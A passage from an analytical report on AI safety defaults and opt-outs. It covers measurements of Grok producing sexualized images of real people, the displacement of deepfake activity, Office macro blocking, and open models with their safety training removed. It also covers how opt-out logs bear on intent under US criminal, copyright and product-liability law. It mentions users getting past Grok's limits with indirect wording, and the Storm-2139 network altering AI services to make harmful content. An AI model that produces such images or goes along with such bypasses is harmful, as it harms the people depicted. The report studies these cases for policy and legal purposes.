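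The later drop to under 10 per cent is harder to explain. AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, so much of the fall came on or before the day X announced its block. X may have introduced the block before announcing it. Users may also have grown wary, because regulators were opening investigations and Musk had said on 3 January that people using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

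Fontana and colleagues later made the most careful check, examining 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to ask for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94 per cent. Without the human check, the estimate would have been 5.3 per cent. The images from another 1,436 conversations had become unavailable, perhaps because X had removed some of them. If all of these were abusive, the true rate was 5.8 per cent.

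This 3 per cent and the Center's 65 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that abuse almost ended. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, even an invented one, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request about a real person. They have no data from before the restrictions and state that they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. However, they found new cases throughout the five weeks, and on one day the rate exceeded 6 per cent.

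Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts about people who had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later, according to Malwarebytes, while chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. With so few prompts, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be chance. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that Grok's public account was by then no longer producing nearly as many images. Such a test can reveal a weak protection even when few people are exploiting it, but it cannot measure how many people are.

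In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos, some of famous women, that users had made with Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image and video tool. Some users got around the limits with indirect wording, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The same month, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law. It welcomed their new safeguards but asked them to show that these work. The companies are to report regularly to the regulator on this, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, so the regulator may eventually see counts of misuse from before and after the safeguards, which the public doesn't have.

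### What Grok can teach about defaults

The episode is good evidence that the amount of misuse can change very quickly when a product changes. Millions of sexualized images appeared within days of a new button and a burst of publicity, and most of the output seems to have stopped within days of the restrictions. Many of the people involved were probably opportunistic, because an $8 subscription would hardly have stopped determined misusers.

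People who stopped making these images on X may have moved to Grok's standalone app or website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still let people make pictures without a subscription. The website did not require a login, according to *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Without counts from the app and the website before and after 9 January, nobody can say how much of the fall on X came from people moving to them. Even a complete move to the app would have changed the harm somewhat, since an image made in private does not automatically appear beneath the victim's own post.

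Users also had reason to change their requests. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 5 per cent of requests were for swimwear, while 54 per cent were for another kind of sexualized outfit or a bikini. A company that tracked the word "bikini" would have greatly overestimated how much the victims' situation had improved.

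No stage of the episode tested a safety default with a deliberate opt-out. The paywall added friction, but subscribers did not read a description of the risk or accept it. Payment did create a billing record, which CIR argues makes abusers easier to trace and to keep out after a ban. The block of 14 January was a locked protection, so users could not opt out of it. The closest thing to an acknowledgement was a box on the Grok website that users ticked to confirm their age, without proof. Its effect on misuse is unknown.

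### Measuring displacement

When one source of abuse closes, activity on similar sites may rise for unrelated reasons, so a test of whether the abuse moved there has to estimate how much activity those sites would have had anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, attempted this for two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down.

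They studied three other sites that had sections for deepfakes alongside sections for other pornography. For each deepfake section they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of the other sections that had followed the same path before the events. If Yⱼₜ is the number of posts in comparison section j in week t, and wⱼ is its weight, then

estimated effect in week t = actual deepfake posts − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

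The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one comparison section has a weight of 0.6 and receives 500 posts in a week, and another has a weight of 0.4 and receives 1,000. The method predicts 700 deepfake posts, so if 900 appear, the estimated effect is 200 additional posts.

On one site, the deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted. A section of the forum 4chan, where most of the sampled threads began with a request for a sexual deepfake, received 3,294 more. On the third site, the number of posts tagged as AI-generated rose, but the number tagged as fakes or celebrities did not clearly change.

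To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for every comparison section as if the events had targeted it. On the first site, the deepfake section stood out most among 27 sections, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The 4chan result is weaker because there were only ten sections to rank and the forum was offline for much of late April.

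Displacement is probably not the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes gathered 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Unless it was far busier at the end, its former users would have had to post much more than before to add 737 posts a week to one site. Demand for deepfakes was probably growing as well. Activity on that first site also began to rise in March, before either event, perhaps because people expected the law or because British rules on illegal content were taking effect.

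### Office macros and the attackers' next move

Microsoft's 2022 decision to have Office block macros in files from the internet is much closer to a safety default. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals used them to infect computers by emailing documents and persuading recipients to enable the macros. According to Sophos, the block applies by default to Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word, and organizations can set a different policy.

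In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the security company Proofpoint reported that email attack campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns that used Windows shortcut files or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175 per cent. Container files can get round Office's macro block because it relies on a tag that marks a file as coming from the internet, and a document inside a container may not carry the tag.

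The counts give a different impression from the percentages. Campaigns using the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 to about 21, according to Dataconomy (2022), while campaigns using the alternative files rose from about 70 to almost 200, according to Computer Weekly. The total rose from about 140 to about 220. Some campaigns may be counted twice, because an attacker can put a macro document inside a container, but the figures show no sign that attacks as a whole declined.

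The 66 per cent also does not measure the effect of the default alone. Microsoft announced restrictions on an older type of macro in October 2021 and on the common type in February 2022, and the rollout was still under way when the count ended. Attackers were partly responding to the announcements. One criminal group also caused a spike in March 2022 that interrupted the downward trend.

The default may still have protected people. If, for example, one in five macro campaigns infected somebody but only one in twenty of the new campaigns does, infections could fall even though attacks rise. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not victims, so its data don't show whether this happened. The attackers were also determined and worked for profit, so their response is a poor guide to how opportunistic misusers would react.

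### Models with the protections removed

People blocked by an AI product's safety defaults may switch to an open model whose safety training somebody has removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, or about 179 million times in total.

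The 179 million downloads do not represent 179 million people, because one person may download a model many times and automated systems download models too. The downloads also aren't evidence that people left a hosted product because of its filters, since some users want privacy and others are researchers or write adult fiction.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original models from copies that others have repackaged to run on ordinary computers. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. An AI model did the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

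The monthly number of originals rose from about 89 to about 338 after a tool that made the removal much easier appeared in November 2025. As with Grok, a sharp increase followed a fall in the effort required. But applications that use these models had begun to multiply months earlier, when the models became easier to install, so the supply of models and their use can grow at different times. A company that tightens a default could check whether downloads of these models jump in the following weeks, but downloads change for many other reasons, so only a very large shift to these models would be detectable.

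### A plan for testing one default

Suppose a company's writing assistant has a harassment filter that is off by default, and the company wants to turn it on by default but still let users turn it off. It could test the change as follows.

1. Count accounts, not messages. An account is a misuser if the assistant writes at least one message for it in four weeks that mocks or threatens a named private person. In the data of Fontana and colleagues, nine users made a fifth of the confirmed requests, so a count of messages could change because a few people went on holiday.
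2. Measure misuse for four weeks before announcing anything, so that users cannot react in advance as the macro attackers did.
3. Give half of the accounts the new default at random, and change nothing else for four weeks. Compare the whole of each half, including the people who switch the filter off. Leaving them out would remove many of the misusers from one side of the comparison.
4. Use a separate classifier to find suspicious messages in both halves, and have people confirm them without knowing which half each came from.
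5. Follow the accounts that misused the assistant before the test. Check whether those with the filter on reword their requests, move to the company's other products or cancel more often than those without it.

The number of accounts needed depends on how common misuse is and how large a fall the company wants to detect. If p₁ is the share of accounts that misuse the assistant without the new default, and p₂ the share with it, each half needs about

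n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of showing a difference when there is none. The table assumes that 2 accounts in 1,000 misuse the assistant under the old default.

| True fall in misusers | Accounts needed in each half | Misusers expected, old default | Misusers expected, new default |
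|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,500 | 47 | 24 |
| 25% | 110,000 | 220 | 165 |
| 10% | 743,000 | 1,486 | 1,337 |

The middle row is a reasonable target for a large product. If reviewers confirm 58 per cent of what the classifier flags, as in the study of Grok, they would have to check about 660 accounts to find the 385 misusers. Even then, with 220 misusers in one half and 165 in the other, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 per cent.

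If a default cut misuse by 25 per cent, a company that tested it on half of its 20,000 accounts would expect about 15 misusers in that half and 20 in the other, which is far too few to distinguish the fall from chance. The company could run the test for longer or pool its results with similar companies. If it does neither, it should describe the result as inconclusive, because a test this small could miss the effect of a default that works well.

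No test of this kind can measure the rarest and most serious misuse. If one account in a million uses the assistant to drive someone towards suicide, a trial with 220,000 accounts would include 0.2 such cases on average. Yet in the earlier model of a million users, a few determined people caused most of the harm. To learn how well the filter stops such people, the company needs to have testers try to defeat it, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, and to investigate every serious incident it discovers.

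## What switching off a protection proves about the user's intent

Suppose a contractor's coding agent destroyed a client's records, and the log shows that he turned off the approval prompts that morning. For most serious offences, a prosecutor must still prove his state of mind about the loss. The log's value as evidence depends on the mental state the offence requires, what he had read before he opted out, and how many innocent people change the same setting.

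### The four mental states

An opt-out record is most useful for proving recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. A warning the user read helps prove this only if it described the harm that followed. If it said that the agent could delete client folders without asking, and the user then connected a client folder and left the agent unattended, the user can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger. A warning about "unexpected results" would prove much less, as would a detailed warning about prompt injection if no attacker was involved and the agent simply misinterpreted its task.

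The prosecutor also has to show that the risk was substantial and that no law-abiding person in the user's position would have taken it. Suppose the user had backed up the records that morning, and the backup later turned out to be corrupt. He read the same warning and made the same click, but he had good reason to think a deletion would delay the client by an hour at most.

Knowledge is harder to prove, because the user must have been practically certain that the records would be lost. A warning that they might be lost does not show that the user knew they would be. Warnings can help more when the offence depends on knowing a fact. For example, a warning that named the client can help show that the user knew whose files they were.

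Opting out can even remove evidence of what the user knew. If he had left the approval prompts on, the log might have recorded him approving a command that named the client's records. Instead, it records only his decision to turn the prompts off, hours before the agent chose any command.

A log entry showing that a user switched off confirmation prompts rarely shows why. Someone who wants to destroy records leaves the same entry as someone who wants to finish sooner. An instruction to delete the backups too, or a false explanation to the client afterwards, would be better evidence of intent, and either would count against the user just as much if he had left the prompts on.

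Negligence does not require awareness, so the prosecutor does not need the contractor's acknowledgement of the warning. The warning may still help show what a careful contractor would have known. But if it recommended working in an isolated container and he did so, the record helps his defence.

### How unusual the opt-out is

An opt-out is evidence of misuse only if misusers opt out at a higher rate than harmless users do. The earlier model of a million users had 989,500 harmless users and 10,500 misusers, 900 of whom switched the filter off. The table keeps those 900 opt-outs fixed and varies how many harmless users opt out.

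| Harmless users who opt out | Their number | Misusers as a share of everyone who opts out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 48% |
| 3% | 29,685 | 2.9% |
| 8.6% | 84,814 | 1.05% |
| 25% | 247,375 | 0.36% |

Misusers make up 1.05 per cent of all users. If 3 per cent of harmless users opt out, someone who has opted out is almost three times as likely as the average user to be a misuser, but there is still a 97 per cent chance that they are harmless. If 25 per cent of harmless users opt out, opting out is some evidence of innocence, because people who do so are less likely than average to be misusers.

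The general rule uses odds, which here means the number of misusers for each harmless user. If m is the share of misusers who opt out and h is the share of harmless users who do, then

odds after seeing the opt-out = odds before × (m ÷ h).

In the model, m is 900 ÷ 10,500, or 8.6 per cent. When h is also 8.6 per cent, opting out is no evidence of the user's intent. The bottom row of the table is plausible, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

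Gating the opt-out makes it strong evidence of misuse in the top row only because that figure assumes the gate puts off nearly all the harmless users and none of the misusers. If the gate reduced both groups by the same proportion, misusers would still be 2.9 per cent of those who got through. A gate that works well keeps out a larger proportion of misusers than of harmless users. If it admitted 990 harmless users and ten misusers, the share would be 1 per cent, and passing the gate would not be suspicious at all.

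Even 48 per cent is below the "more likely than not" standard that a plaintiff must meet in an ordinary civil case, and far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The figure also describes a group, while a court has to decide about one person. A maker can reasonably use such figures to decide which accounts to review, but not to accuse anyone.

The order of events can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of the 900 misusers switched the filter off within ten minutes of having a plainly abusive request blocked, but only 0.1 per cent of the 29,685 harmless users did. That sequence would identify 720 misusers and about 30 harmless users, so 96 per cent of those identified would be misusers. These inputs are invented too, but they show why a maker should keep the blocked request alongside the record of the switch.

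### Using a switch and defeating a lock

A maker that provides an off switch gives users permission to turn the protection off, but someone who defeats a locked protection has no such permission. The difference matters under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information.

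The leading case on exceeding authorised access is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, offered by a man working with the FBI. Van Buren used his valid login, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

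The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer system. Van Buren could enter the database, so his corrupt motive did not make the search a crime under this law. The Court added that if breaking any computer-use policy were a crime, people who checked sports scores at work would be criminals.

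The employee who uses Copilot Chat's switch to write a degrading story about a colleague is in a similar position, because his employer gave him the switch for investigations. The employer can dismiss him and the colleague may be able to sue, but after *Van Buren* his bad purpose alone should not make him guilty of hacking. The case is harder if he got the switch by lying about his job, because Van Buren did not lie to get his login.

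Law professor Orin Kerr reads the decision as requiring a person to bypass a gate that is down, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates. Either way, a user who talks a chatbot out of a locked refusal fits the test awkwardly, because she has a valid account and the model generates its answer rather than retrieving it from a folder she may not open.

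When a user acts through an AI agent, it may also be unclear who accessed the system. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an AI shopping agent made by Perplexity that used customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court held that it was the customer who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The holding depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's own computer and did not communicate with Amazon directly. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and the court did not decide whether the access was authorized, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

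On that reasoning, a user who turns off approval prompts may herself "access" any system her agent enters. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and she may not have known which systems the agent would enter. Her approval of access to that particular system would be much better evidence of intent than her earlier decision to turn off the prompts.

### The copyright rule against circumvention

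Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that restricts access to copyrighted material, with some exemptions (U.S. Copyright Office). To circumvent means to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A user who turns off a protection with a switch the copyright owner provided has the owner's authority, and so does not circumvent it under that definition.

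However, the company that supplies the switch may not own the protected work. Reddit sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results, alleging that it bypassed access controls run by Google. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a federal court held that a copyright holder need only have authorized access controls in general, not the particular measure used. One company's barrier can therefore protect another company's material. If a chatbot's maker let users switch off a control on access to someone else's database, those users might still lack the database owner's permission.

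A request to stay out is not a barrier. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher relied on robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs are asked not to visit. The court held that the file was not a technological measure under section 1201, and that nobody had circumvented one anyway. A usage policy that forbids certain requests likewise only asks users to comply, whereas a login check blocks anyone who fails it.

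Most AI filters control what a model will write, not who may open a copyrighted work, so section 1201 of the DMCA applies poorly to them. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful output. The Register of Copyrights recommended against it in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201.

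The researchers lost, but the Copyright Office's reasoning still helped them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office made clear that using prompts to get past a model's guardrails does not by itself violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The AI company can still close the user's account for breaking its terms.

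### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a scheme to misuse AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 used customers' login credentials that had leaked online to enter AI services and alter what those services would do. They then resold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. The court issued an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation.

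Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four people and brings claims under the CFAA, section 1201 and other laws. The allegation of unauthorized access does not depend on what anyone wrote in a prompt. The account holders had not opted out of anything, and using a stolen key to enter someone else's account is a far clearer case of unauthorized access than anything Van Buren did.

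The complaint also accuses seven alleged end users of knowingly using the network's tools to get into Microsoft's systems. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without consent, but the other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms of use. If these allegations are true, the break-in is good evidence that all seven meant to enter without permission. It does not show that the other three meant to abuse anyone, and they may simply have wanted a paid service for free.

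Casual users also sometimes try to provoke a model out of curiosity or amusement, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. A teenager who gets a chatbot to swear may have deliberately defeated a locked protection, but that doesn't show he wanted to hurt anyone. Sending the result to a victim would be much better evidence of intent to harm.

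### What prompts can prove

A federal prosecution in Wisconsin shows how prompts can serve as evidence. The government accuses Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make obscene pictures of children. It alleges that he wrote prompts for such pictures and gave further instructions to keep adults out of them, according to the court opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Investigators recovered the prompts from his devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. He also allegedly explained his process in messages to a 15-year-old boy and sent him images.

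If a jury accepts these allegations, it will hardly need to know whether he switched off a filter. One ambiguous prompt can produce an unwanted image, but a person who keeps refining his instructions towards the same result probably isn't getting it by accident. The messages are evidence of what he did with the images afterwards. The software ran on his own machine, so no company had a log of his requests, and the case began when Instagram reported his account.

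Proof of intent does not always secure a conviction. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a charge that the defendant possessed obscene images. Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and the government conceded that the images did not show a real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor, but has not been convicted of them.

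A prompt proves much less about a user's intent when it gives an agent a broad task. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a comprehensive report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that such a general instruction is not evidence that the user knew about the copying or deliberately avoided finding out.

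One proposal is for courts to examine how an AI agent worked, including its safety architecture, to trace the human choices behind the harm it caused. If a user had removed a check on what the agent could download, that removal would be one of those choices. The user's reason would still matter, since he might have wanted protected material or might have removed the check because it kept blocking his own files. The proposal is a method for weighing evidence, and courts have not adopted it as a rule.

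### Why people may blame the switch too much

Jurors and managers may read more into an opt-out than the evidence supports, because opting out is an act, and people tend to blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. In a 1991 study, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people to judge John, a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. John knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet when the opponent chooses it himself. John wants the same outcome in both versions, but participants often judged him less harshly when he kept quiet.

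Jay Jamison, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment in 2020 with 313 people, each of whom judged only one version. Those who read about the recommendation rated John's behaviour as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also tended to see more intent in it, although his aim was the same in both versions. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues found a similar average difference between acts and omissions, though results varied widely between studies.

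Two employees might each ask a chatbot for the same degrading story about a colleague, one after switching off a filter and the other using a product that ships with its filter off. Observers would probably judge the first employee more harshly, although none of the studies of acts and omissions in this report tested AI filters. Both employees made the request, which is the act that harms the colleague. Switching off the filter is evidence that the first employee had a moment to reconsider, but the second may have wanted the story just as much.

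The second employee may not know that his product has a filter. In the experiment, John knew what his silence would cause, so the results do not apply directly to someone who has never opened the settings menu. Criminal law also treats omissions more leniently than acts, and usually punishes them only if the person had a legal duty to act.

One way to limit this bias is to tell whoever is judging the case how common the opt-out is. An employer who learns that a quarter of its engineers work with the prompts off is less likely to treat one engineer's setting as proof of bad intent.

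### When a click counts as agreement

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US federal appeals court held that clicking a button to download free software did not bind people to licence terms they could see only by scrolling further down the page. US courts now generally ask whether the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

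*Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how strictly a court can apply this test. A customer who had bought a trial of ClassPass, a fitness class subscription, sued over later charges, and the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate disputes. She had clicked through several sign-up screens that mentioned the company's terms. According to one, "signing up" meant agreeing to them, but the button was labelled "Continue". The Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that she had not unambiguously agreed.

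The maker of an AI tool can make an opt-out harder to mistake for a step in the installation by stating on the button what the user is agreeing to. The label "Turn off approval prompts and accept the risk of deleted files" is clumsy, but it includes both the change and the risk.

An enforceable acknowledgement may prove nothing about what the user knew. A contract can bind someone who never read it, provided the notice was clear enough and the click showed agreement, but recklessness in criminal law requires that the person was actually aware of the risk.

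In most US states a minor can cancel a contract, so a 15-year-old's acceptance of the terms may not bind her. But if she told a friend, "It says this could wipe the school's server, let's try it", the message is evidence that she understood the danger, whether or not the contract is cancelled. Ticking a box to confirm that she is 18 doesn't prove her age or that she understood the danger.

### What the record has to contain

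A record is useful as evidence only if someone can later connect a particular person with a particular warning and a particular action.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person who acted | Whose state of mind is in question | Colleagues share an account, or a thief uses it |
| The exact text on the screen | Which risk the person could have known about | The log keeps only the word "accepted", and the maker has since rewritten the warning |
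| The scope of the opt-out | Whether it covered the action that did the harm | One broad permission covers actions that nobody had pictured |
| The time of the opt-out and its expiry | Whether the warning was recent, and what happened just before and after | The program saved an acceptance a year ago and never asked again |
| The person's authority | Whether they were entitled to take the risk for others | A junior employee accepted on behalf of the whole company |

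Identity is the easiest of these to get wrong. If four people share a login, the record shows only that one of them, or someone else with the password, changed the setting. Storm-2139 is an extreme example: the accounts were stolen, so a log of them would have pointed to Microsoft's innocent customers. The record should also mark any setting that came from an administrator's configuration file instead of a click.

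A maker can also record how long the warning stayed open. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs about 30 seconds to read a 120-word warning. If the contractor closed it after one second, he almost certainly did not read it then, and the prosecutor will need other evidence that he knew the risk. If it was open for 40 seconds, he had time to read it but may have been doing something else. A correct answer to a short question about the consequence, such as which folders the agent will be able to delete, would be better evidence that he understood the warning than the time it stayed open.

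A separate record should show whether the user had authority to take the risk, because the property at risk often belongs to someone else. The contractor can accept the loss of his own files, but not of his client's. A record that the client agreed to unattended work on a copy of the data would help him considerably. If she had told him in writing to keep the prompts on, her message would be stronger evidence against him than the maker's standard warning, because the records at risk were hers and she was writing about this particular job.

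Design can also push people into opting out. If a tool interrupts its user every minute with a prompt that has a bright "Turn off all checks" button and hides narrower options in a submenu, clicking that button is weak evidence that the user weighed the danger. Regulators already question whether clicks like this show consent. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that included enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent.

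Employers can also pressure users to opt out. If a manager sets a deadline that nobody can meet with the prompts on, and tells the team to "do whatever it takes", each developer's log will show a voluntary opt-out. Anyone assessing intent should read the manager's message alongside those logs. The message does not excuse a developer who knew that the agent was about to destroy a client's records, but it helps explain why he took the risk, and it is evidence of what the manager was prepared to disregard.

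## How much liability stays with the maker

Someone who has accepted a product's risks in writing may still have a claim against the maker if it harms them, and so may anyone else it harms. US courts worked out much of the relevant law in cases about machines, often ones where an employer had removed a guard and an employee had lost a hand. Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, usually bars employees from suing their employer, so they sued the manufacturer.

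Each state has its own product law, and a court in one state need not follow decisions from another. The machines in these cases also left the maker's control once they were sold, whereas the maker of a hosted AI product can change it every day. These cases are still the closest precedents for a protection that somebody has switched off.

### Guards that were missing, removed or built to come off

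In 1966 John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, was working an evening shift at a punch press in New Jersey. He reached in to straighten a metal disc just as his foot came down on the pedal, and the press crushed his right hand. Havir, the manufacturer, had fitted no safety device near the punch because manufacturers customarily left that to the buyer. An engineer testified that buyers "almost never" fitted one, and that Havir could have used two widely spaced buttons to keep both of the operator's hands away from the punch.

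According to Casebriefs, the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* (1972) that manufacturers must install safety devices wherever feasible, and it ordered a new trial in the case, which the lower courts had dismissed. An AI developer that ships a filter switched off, knowing that few deployers will turn it on, takes a similar risk of liability. It could reply that no single filter suits every product. The engineer in *Bexiga* conceded that guardrails didn't suit every job, since they would have blocked a four-foot pipe, but he thought the two buttons would suit every normal use of the press.

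Reed-Prentice, by contrast, did fit a guard to its plastic-moulding machine, a gate that covered the moulds and stopped the machine when open. The buyer cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a continuous cord. Gerald Robinson, aged 17 and three weeks into the job, got his hand through the hole while the machine was running. Reed-Prentice had seen the same hole in the customer's earlier machines and had refused in writing to change the design. The machine cost $28,000, and an expert described two changes that would have made it safe for moulding beads, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500.

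In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, nevertheless dismissed Robinson's claim. The majority judged the machine as sold, with the gate that made such an accident impossible. It held that a manufacturer is not responsible if a customer later makes a substantial modification that destroys a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale to handing a loaded gun to a boy, because Reed-Prentice knew that this customer could not make its beads without cutting the hole.

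Downloading an open-weight model and retraining it until it stops refusing is much like cutting that hole. A user who tricks a hosted chatbot into ignoring a locked protection is a harder case. The user hasn't altered the product, and the maker still runs it and could fix the weakness, so there is less reason to judge the design only as it was at release.

A built-in off switch is closer to the forklift in the New York Court of Appeals' *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986). Clark Equipment had sold the forklift with a removable overhead guard. Pablo Lopez's employer removed the guards from two of its eight forklifts so they could enter trucks, and its rules limited those two to truck work. Lopez took one to a stack in the warehouse on a clerk's instructions, and a roll of paper fell on his head.

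The court let a jury decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe. *Robinson* did not protect Clark, because there was evidence that Clark had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. Clark therefore had to defend the safety of the forklift with the guard off, although the ruling did not make it liable. The maker of a coding agent with a bypass mode should expect to have to defend the agent's safety in that mode.

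In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, Lopez argued that Clark, the forklift's manufacturer, should have added an interlock to stop the forks rising above the driver's head while the guard was off. A judge who had dissented in the lower court thought this went too far, because manufacturers would then need a second safety device in case someone removed the first. He acknowledged that New Jersey already recognized such a duty where normal work requires people to remove a guard frequently.

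An interlock for a coding agent could restrict bypass mode to running inside a container. Anthropic recommends a container but does not require one, so a plaintiff who lost files could argue that the interlock would have cost little and prevented the loss.

A safeguard can also be so poor that the maker remains liable after someone removes it. Peter Smith, a farmer, owned a post-hole digger with a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield hit the ground during digging and kept breaking, and after about four years he threw it away. A new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break again. He then lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter caught her jacket in it and lost her right arm.

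In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals upheld a verdict of $8.8 million. The majority reasoned that Smith, the owner, had removed a shield that no longer protected anybody, whereas Robinson's employer had removed a working one to suit itself. Owners, in the majority's view, do not have to keep replacing a badly designed part. The dissenting judge thought the verdict showed a familiar tendency to make the richest defendant pay, since Smith had ignored clear warnings and an intact shield would have prevented the accident.

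This matters for filters that block too much. If a newsroom's chatbot refuses to summarize a third of crime reports, the editor who switches off its filter is more like Smith than Robinson's employer. The maker's records of wrongly blocked requests could then help a plaintiff show that the filter was defective from the start.

### Why a warning is not enough

Wilson Hood read in the manual for his new saw that he should keep the blade guards on. The guards stopped the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood, so he unscrewed them and sawed without them for about twenty minutes. The blade then flew off, cutting through part of his thumb and gashing his leg. Hood had thought the guards were there only to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that the manufacturer should have warned him the blade could come off.

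Hood lost his claim against the saw's maker in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999), which the Fourth Circuit decided under Maryland law. The court counted at least seven clear warnings on the saw and in the manual. It held that a warning need not list every possible consequence, because a label that did would be too long to read. A warning can therefore protect a maker from a civil claim even if it is too general to show that the user knew of the particular danger, which a prosecutor may need to prove.

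But the Fourth Circuit distinguished Hood from people who are merely careless. Everyone's attention lapses, and a manufacturer cannot substitute a label telling people to be careful for reasonable safeguards. In an earlier Maryland case, a saw maker that had supplied no blade guard could not rely on a warning that told users to keep their fingers out of the blade's path. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should likewise do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it.

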